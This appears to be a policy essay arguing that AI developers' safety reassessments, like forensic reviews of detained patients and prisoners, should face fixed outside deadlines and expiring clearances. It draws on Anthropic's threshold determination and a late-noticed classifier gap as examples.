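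If Anthropic did cross the threshold by 15 July, its determination came at least 118 days late. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not crossed by then. Later data did not settle the question. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the company had crossed the threshold, and who decides matters most in such cases.

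Acting on expectations is sensible here because benchmarks measure finished models, so by the time they show faster progress, the research behind it is over. The policy allows for this by covering a doubling that the company will "observe or expect". But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not discuss.

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical AI development work, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically and report its progress. It does not have to stop training or using any model, so "activated" also sounds more drastic than what the policy requires. Anthropic separately commits to delay if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

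The determination may not trigger these other duties. The policy defines a model as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold, but the November determination concerned the company's pace and its future models. On a literal reading, Anthropic could have met the threshold without having any highly capable model, and the rule requiring a full outside review would not yet apply. The distinction may matter little in practice, because the company promises review by at least one outside expert in its plans for this threshold.

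### Who pays when reassessment is late

When a forensic reassessment is late, the old rating stands and detention usually continues. Daniel Faulkner, a life prisoner in England, spent about ten extra months in prison because his Parole Board review was late. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court awarded him £6,500, about £650 for each lost month. Another prisoner, who would not have been released sooner, received £300 for the anxiety and frustration caused by a six-month delay to his hearing. The prisoner suffers nearly all the harm from such a delay, and such small awards give a government department little reason to hurry.

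English law reverses the default for patients without a restriction order. The hospital's power to detain them expires unless their clinician examines them and renews it in time, so the hospital has a strong reason to meet the deadline.

When an AI developer is late with a reassessment, or nobody realises that one is due, the old clearance stands and people go on using the model. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a gap in Anthropic's classifiers for known chemical and biological weapons lasted eleven months before the company noticed it. The company then revised its earlier rating for the worse. Until then, the public had a more favourable rating than the safeguards justified.

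The person who loses by a delay is not always able to end it.

| Situation | What continues in the meantime | Who loses | Can they force a reassessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detained patient has recovered | Detention | The patient | Yes, by applying to a tribunal |
| A discharged patient has relapsed | Life in the community | The patient and possible victims | Victims cannot, but clinicians and the Justice Secretary can act |
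| A released model has become more dangerous | Use of the model | The public | No |
| A withheld model has become safe enough | The restriction | The developer and its customers | The developer can |

A developer will therefore tend to reassess quickly when the result could clear a model for sale and slowly when it could restrict one. Hospitals and parole boards tend to reassess faster when the result could restrict someone than when it could free them, because the public hears about a patient who attacks someone after release but seldom about one who stayed locked up a year too long. Developers need outside pressure to do reassessments that could lead to restriction, and hospitals and parole boards need it for those that could lead to release.

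Having clearance expire on the date reassessment is due would put some of that pressure on developers. Suppose a model earns $50 million a month and its reassessment runs two months late. Under the present default, the developer keeps the $100 million earned during the delay. If the clearance expired, the developer would lose that money by finishing late, so it would probably finish on time.

An expiry date could lead a developer to rush the tests, and customers such as hospitals could lose a service they depend on. A milder rule could let existing users continue but bar the developer from adding new tools, or from using the model to help build its successor, until the reassessment is complete.

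Anthropic's November pause on general releases, which Eadicicco reported, is a voluntary version of the stricter default. The company now withholds new advanced models from public use until the safety work is done, but it can also end the pause.

### The argument for adopting forensic rules

Someone who wants AI rules to follow forensic practice could argue as follows:

1. Risk assessments become less reliable with time.
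2. The party under assessment should not be the only one to decide when a new assessment is due.
3. In forensic practice, fixed maximum intervals with early review on request have worked.
4. AI rules should therefore have both.

A developer can object that it makes and logs every change to its model, whereas doctors neither make nor log every change in a patient. If each logged change triggered a reassessment, every change would be covered and unchanged models would be left alone, so scheduled reassessments would be unnecessary.

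This is a good reason to reassess unchanged models less often than patients, but not to drop the maximum interval. The log records only what the developer did, so it omits what others learned, such as a new jailbreak or a better harness that a customer built. It may also miss the developer's own mistakes. Anthropic controlled its classifiers and still took eleven months to find the gap. The developer also holds the log, so outsiders cannot use it to start a reassessment unless a rule gives them access.

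In both forensic practice and frontier AI, the party that gains from delaying a reassessment should not control its timing. Detained patients usually want to be reassessed, so forensic law mainly addresses delay by the hospital or the state, which holds the records, controls the detention, and can let an old rating stand. An AI developer is in the hospital's position, and it gains from delay whenever an honest reassessment might restrict a profitable model.

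A critic may reply that the patient's power to demand a review comes from the right to liberty, which doesn't apply to AI models. No one is detained in the AI case, and the company that sells the model is asking for fewer reviews. On this view, a court has no reason to hear a request when no person's freedom is at stake.

But the law often sets when safety checks are due even where nobody's liberty is at stake. In Britain, a car more than three years old needs a safety test every year, and its owner generally cannot drive it on public roads once the certificate has expired. The rule protects other road users, and it applies even to owners who are sure their cars are fine. Lawmakers could likewise let a regulator or a panel of scientists order a model to be reassessed.

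The critic is still right that a regulator may have less motive to use such a power than a detained patient has to apply for release. The patient wants to go home and will usually keep trying, while a regulator has many models to watch and a limited budget, and may prefer not to confront a large company. A rule that only permits the regulator to act is therefore a weak substitute for the patient's right. A duty to respond to well-founded requests within a set time would come closer. Lawmakers would also need a way to stop competitors from making repeated nuisance requests, as German courts can with detainees.

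The claim that forensic intervals have worked is the weakest part of the argument. There is little evidence for a six-month interval, even for patients, and no good study compares hospitals that have a maximum interval with similar ones that do not. In *H.W. v. Germany*, a Berlin court reviewed a man's detention but still relied on an expert report more than twelve years old. There is even less evidence for early review on request, since California does not yet collect all the figures needed to show how often it helps.

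Even if forensic rules cannot be said to have worked, a deadline that an outside party sets and can check gets most reassessments done and exposes the late ones. GAO could count the late reviews in federal prisons, but nobody can count the times a developer failed to determine that its model had changed when it should have. This is a reason for AI rules to copy the outside deadline, though not the six-month interval, and to require fresh evidence so that an old report cannot satisfy the deadline.
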